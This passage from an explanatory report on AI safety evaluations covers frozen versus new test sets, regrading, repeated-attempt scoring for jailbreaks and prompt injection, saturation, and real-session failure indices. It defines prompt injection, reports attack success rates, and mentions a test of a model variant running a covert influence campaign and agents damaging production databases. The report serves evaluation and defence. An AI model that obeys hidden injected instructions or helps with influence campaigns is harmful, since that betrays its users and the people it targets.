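| Frozen set | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| New set | 12% | 5% |

If the developer publishes only the old version's result on the frozen set and the new version's result on the new set, the failure rate appears to have risen from 1% to 5%. If the developer publishes both versions' results on both sets, readers can see that the new version is better on both and that the new set is much harder.

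Scores on the frozen set have little room to improve, but the set can still catch old problems that return. OpenAI, for example, checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds of testing. The new set can show differences between model versions and cover risks that the old one left out, as Anthropic's drug questions did.

A frozen test has to keep the same grader, grading instructions and policy. If any of these must change, the developer can regrade the old version's stored answers under the new setup. Suppose the old version failed 4% of prompts under the old grader, and the new version fails 5% under a stricter one. If the stricter grader fails 7% of the old version's stored answers, the new version has improved by two points. The reported failure rate still rose from 4% to 5% because the stricter grading added three points.

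To compare a new version's answers with an old version's, a developer has to keep a dated copy of each release, or at least its answers. Copies are better because they can be run on prompts written later.

Models may do well on a frozen prompt set because developers have trained on similar prompts, while a new set can be unfair to the old version. For GPT-6 Astra, attacker models wrote a fixed set of jailbreaks under instructions to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the scores of Astra's predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which guards against memorised defences but doesn't correct for targeting earlier models. OpenAI's multi-turn test is closer to fair because the attacker adapts to the model being tested.

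### Counting repeated attacks

A developer can also get more out of a nearly saturated test by changing what counts as a pass. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, OpenAI gives the attacker several attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a model resists each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, its chance of resisting all n is

rⁿ

A model that resists 99% of single attempts and one that resists 99.9% differ by less than a point. Over 100 attempts, the first resists all of them 37% of the time and the second does so 90% of the time, a gap of about 54 points.

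Real attempts are rarely independent. *Section 8* gives results for Mythos Preview on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The attacker succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 100 would have succeeded about 9.5% of the time, so some targets were probably much harder to attack than others.

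The repeated-attempt measure suits jailbreaks and prompt injections, since a determined attacker will try again. It would exaggerate the danger for someone who asks only one ambiguous medical question.

### The cards of autumn 2026

OpenAI still uses the Production Benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 release, and now grades the model's actions as well as its answers. According to OpenAI, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across these evaluations. OpenAI also charts safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both. The October addendum did not include this check for over-refusal.

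Other tests are also nearing saturation. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. That is a 94% drop in failures, and the next release can gain at most 0.21 percentage points on this test. Astra scored 99.99% on a related test in which users try to override a developer's instructions. OpenAI has already dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

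Anthropic's recent results are more mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. So the category Anthropic added for Mythos Preview still distinguished its models months later. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often, and a single score could have hidden either result.

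A saturated refusal test can make two models look equally safe, but a saturated test of a dangerous ability leaves open how much more a model could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of how well a variant without the usual safety training can run a covert influence campaign. The variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with higher risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appears saturated and partly because the targets were simulated people.

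The verdicts in these cards are often imprecise. OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 "on par" with its predecessor after declines in six of nine categories, and Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 "broadly comparable" to Opus 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's November card, that its biological risk scores went up again and nobody outside the company knows what score would have triggered stricter precautions. For harmful compliance, developers could publish in advance a separate non-inferiority margin for each serious category, so that the overall rate can't mask a decline in a small one.

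### Failures in real sessions

Arena's Alignment Index, from October 2026, scores failures in real agent sessions. The tasks come from users, so no developer can choose prompts that suit its own model. It may also saturate more slowly than a fixed set of prompts, because people tend to bring harder work as models improve.

The drawback is that two versions no longer face the same tasks. Users may trust a stronger model with a production database after trying a weaker one only on practice files, which gives the stronger model more opportunities to do damage. Its score could be worse than its predecessor's even if it would fail less often on any given task. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to compare sessions with similar tasks and permissions, or replay the same tasks with both versions in a copy of the original environment.
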